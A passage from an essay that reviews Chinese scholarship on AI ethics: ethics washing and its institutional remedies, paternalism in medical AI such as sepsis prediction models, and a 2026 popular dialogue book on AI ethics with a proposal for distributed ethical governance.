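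Yang and Du argue that consumers and authorities also contribute to ethics washing, because they fear AI, doubt that ethical principles work, and demand reassurance that companies then supply. The public isn't to blame for being deceived, but louder demands for ethical AI can produce more ethics washing if nobody improves the checking of companies' claims. A user who believes a false promise of privacy may upload data that they would otherwise have kept to themselves.

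#### What Yang and Du would do

Du's institutional remedies address gaps in knowledge and in the cost of checking. Companies should disclose how they design for ethics and test the result, as far as trade secrets allow. Universities should teach the ethics of technology and explain it to the public. Government should give consumers a practical way to complain, because a single customer can seldom afford to prove a case against a manufacturer. Regulators also need to learn more about ethics, and a third party should take part in enforcement to balance the interests involved.

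In their qualification about trade secrets, Yang and Du don't say who decides when the public's interest in disclosure outweighs a company's claim to secrecy. A company can describe almost anything embarrassing about its software as a trade secret, so without such a rule, companies will tend to withhold the information that would be useful to the public.

They are franker about the conflict between private profit and the public good, which they call the core of the problem. If it can't be resolved, they recommend that companies and regulators be realistic and work together on detailed legal provisions for testing, assessing and tracing ethical compliance. This is hard to reconcile with their own account of the European guidelines, in which industry's influence led to the removal of the red lines. The third party might help, and so might the larger role they demand for ethicists. But they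 also describe academics as open to fame, money and corporate influence, so putting an ethicist on the committee doesn't guarantee independence from industry either.

The other half of the programme concerns moral psychology. Before anything goes wrong, Du wants education and the media to give people realistic expectations of what AI ethics can achieve, and everyone affected by a technology to take part in assessing it during its development. After a scandal, victims should have professional psychological help and the authorities should rebuild public confidence. The help for victims is a welcome proposal that few writers on the subject think of. Rebuilding confidence is more doubtful, because distrust is a reasonable response to a company that has lied about privacy, and the authorities should want it to last until the company has changed.

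Yang and Du's paper appeared in a group of articles that Du planned. The editor's note, which precedes Xia's *The Paradigm of Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), recommends ethical governance as more flexible and quicker to adapt than law. It is more flexible, and it can cover a new kind of robot years before a statute does. But that flexibility also lets companies choose whichever principles suit them, which is why the inflexible red lines would have been worth having.

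### Medical AI that decides for the patient

Paternalism is interfering with someone's choices for that person's own good. The standard example is the traditional doctor who decided what was best and expected the patient to agree. Lv and Du (2026) argue in *Ethical Dilemmas and Governance of Paternalism in Medical Artificial Intelligence* that AI can bring this back in a new form, when a system decides what is best for patients with little or no participation by them or their doctors.

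Software that ranks treatments can limit choice without forbidding any option. The doctor glances at the top-ranked treatment, and both doctor and patient gradually come to treat it as the default. A patient who doesn't understand the recommendation then faces two authorities, the doctor and the software. Lv and Du accept that such guidance can be legitimate in an emergency, in a rare illness, or when the patient cannot judge the options well, provided that the patient can refuse it.

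Besides their objections about autonomy, they argue that a system may satisfy a patient's predicted preferences without doing the patient good, and that its reasoning may be too opaque for anyone to check. It may also repeat bias in its data. They cite a melanoma program that developers in Heidelberg trained on more than 100,000 images of white people's skin. Their most useful evidence concerns a commercial model that hundreds of American hospitals had installed to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When researchers checked the model against the records of some 27,700 patients, it had missed 67% of cases, and it also produced misleading and repetitive alerts. The study dates from 2021, so it is poor evidence about today's models, but it strongly suggests that hospitals will adopt a system, and that doctors may defer to it, before outsiders have tested it properly.

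The remedies are more specific than those for sex robots:

- Patients should consent before staff use a decision aid, and should be free to opt out of AI diagnosis and treatment.
- Doctors should keep a limited authority, with the AI's advice as a reference and never the final decision. They should also learn enough about the system to explain its advice and its uncertainty.
- Designers should find out in advance where patients' values differ, make the software explain its recommendations, and let patients overrule all of them.
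- Developers and outside experts should keep testing the results for bias after the system is in use.

Lv and Du illustrate the doctor's role with another sepsis warning system, TREWS, which doesn't interrupt staff with pop-ups or telephone calls and lets them decide whether and how to respond. The design respects professional judgement, but it also makes alarms easier to ignore, including correct ones, a drawback that Lv and Du don't consider.

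Only this set of proposals goes some way towards ranking its principles. Lv and Du hold that, strictly, no medical measure may go against the express wishes of anyone competent to decide. If a clear-headed care-home resident refuses her medicine, then, neither the robot nor the nurse may override her. When the doctor and the AI disagree, the doctor decides, but should take into account the advice of a system that performs very well.

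Patients who can no longer make decisions are a harder case. Lv and Du mention a proposed tool, P4-LW, that would let people respond to imagined medical situations while they are still competent. The AI would learn their preferences from those answers instead of predicting them from other people's data. This sounds better, but it would help only people who used the tool in time, and a healthy person's answers about life on a ventilator may not match what that person would want later.

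Lv and Du call the result "limited paternalism", within a cooperative relationship of patient, doctor and AI. The label is slightly misleading, because if the patient can overrule every recommendation, the AI is mostly giving advice with a strong default. Tired or frightened people still accept defaults, so the default's influence is probably the paternalism worth limiting.

### A book for the public

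In June 2026 the Shandong Science and Technology Press published *AI伦理十日谈*, a popular dialogue by Du, Li Xia and Liu Bing. The title uses the Chinese name of Boccaccio's *Decameron* and means roughly "Ten days of talk on AI ethics". According to Li, Liu proposed the book by telephone in December 2025, and the three held the conversations in a Shanghai hotel with their editor and several doctoral students. The topics include driverless cars, elder-care robots, companion robots for lovers, privacy, education, medicine and war. Li writes in a later article that Du strongly supported Liu's idea of starting from ordinary life and writing the book as a conversation.

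Li builds on the book but goes beyond it, arguing that ethical governance has failed because it relied on policymakers, manufacturers and designers and left out the public. Li favours "distributed ethical governance", in which everyone from designers to consumers, and even bystanders, shares the task of supervision. China had more than 323 million people aged 60 or over at the end of 2025, and Li expects them and their families to press the makers of elder-care robots for better ethical design. Li concedes that the older approach made it clear whom to hold accountable, but says it breaks down with complex products.

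Du had included users among the responsible parties in 2017, so the two views overlap. But adding every consumer and bystander makes Du's worry about organised irresponsibility more serious, because a manufacturer could say that millions of people had failed to notice the fault. Li's scheme needs to separate the job of reporting a problem from the blame for causing it.

It also has to answer Yang and Du's point that public demand can produce the mere appearance of ethics. Whether demand produces more than that will depend on what people can check. A family will notice if a care robot handles their grandmother roughly, and their complaints may well improve it, but they can't see where it sends its video.
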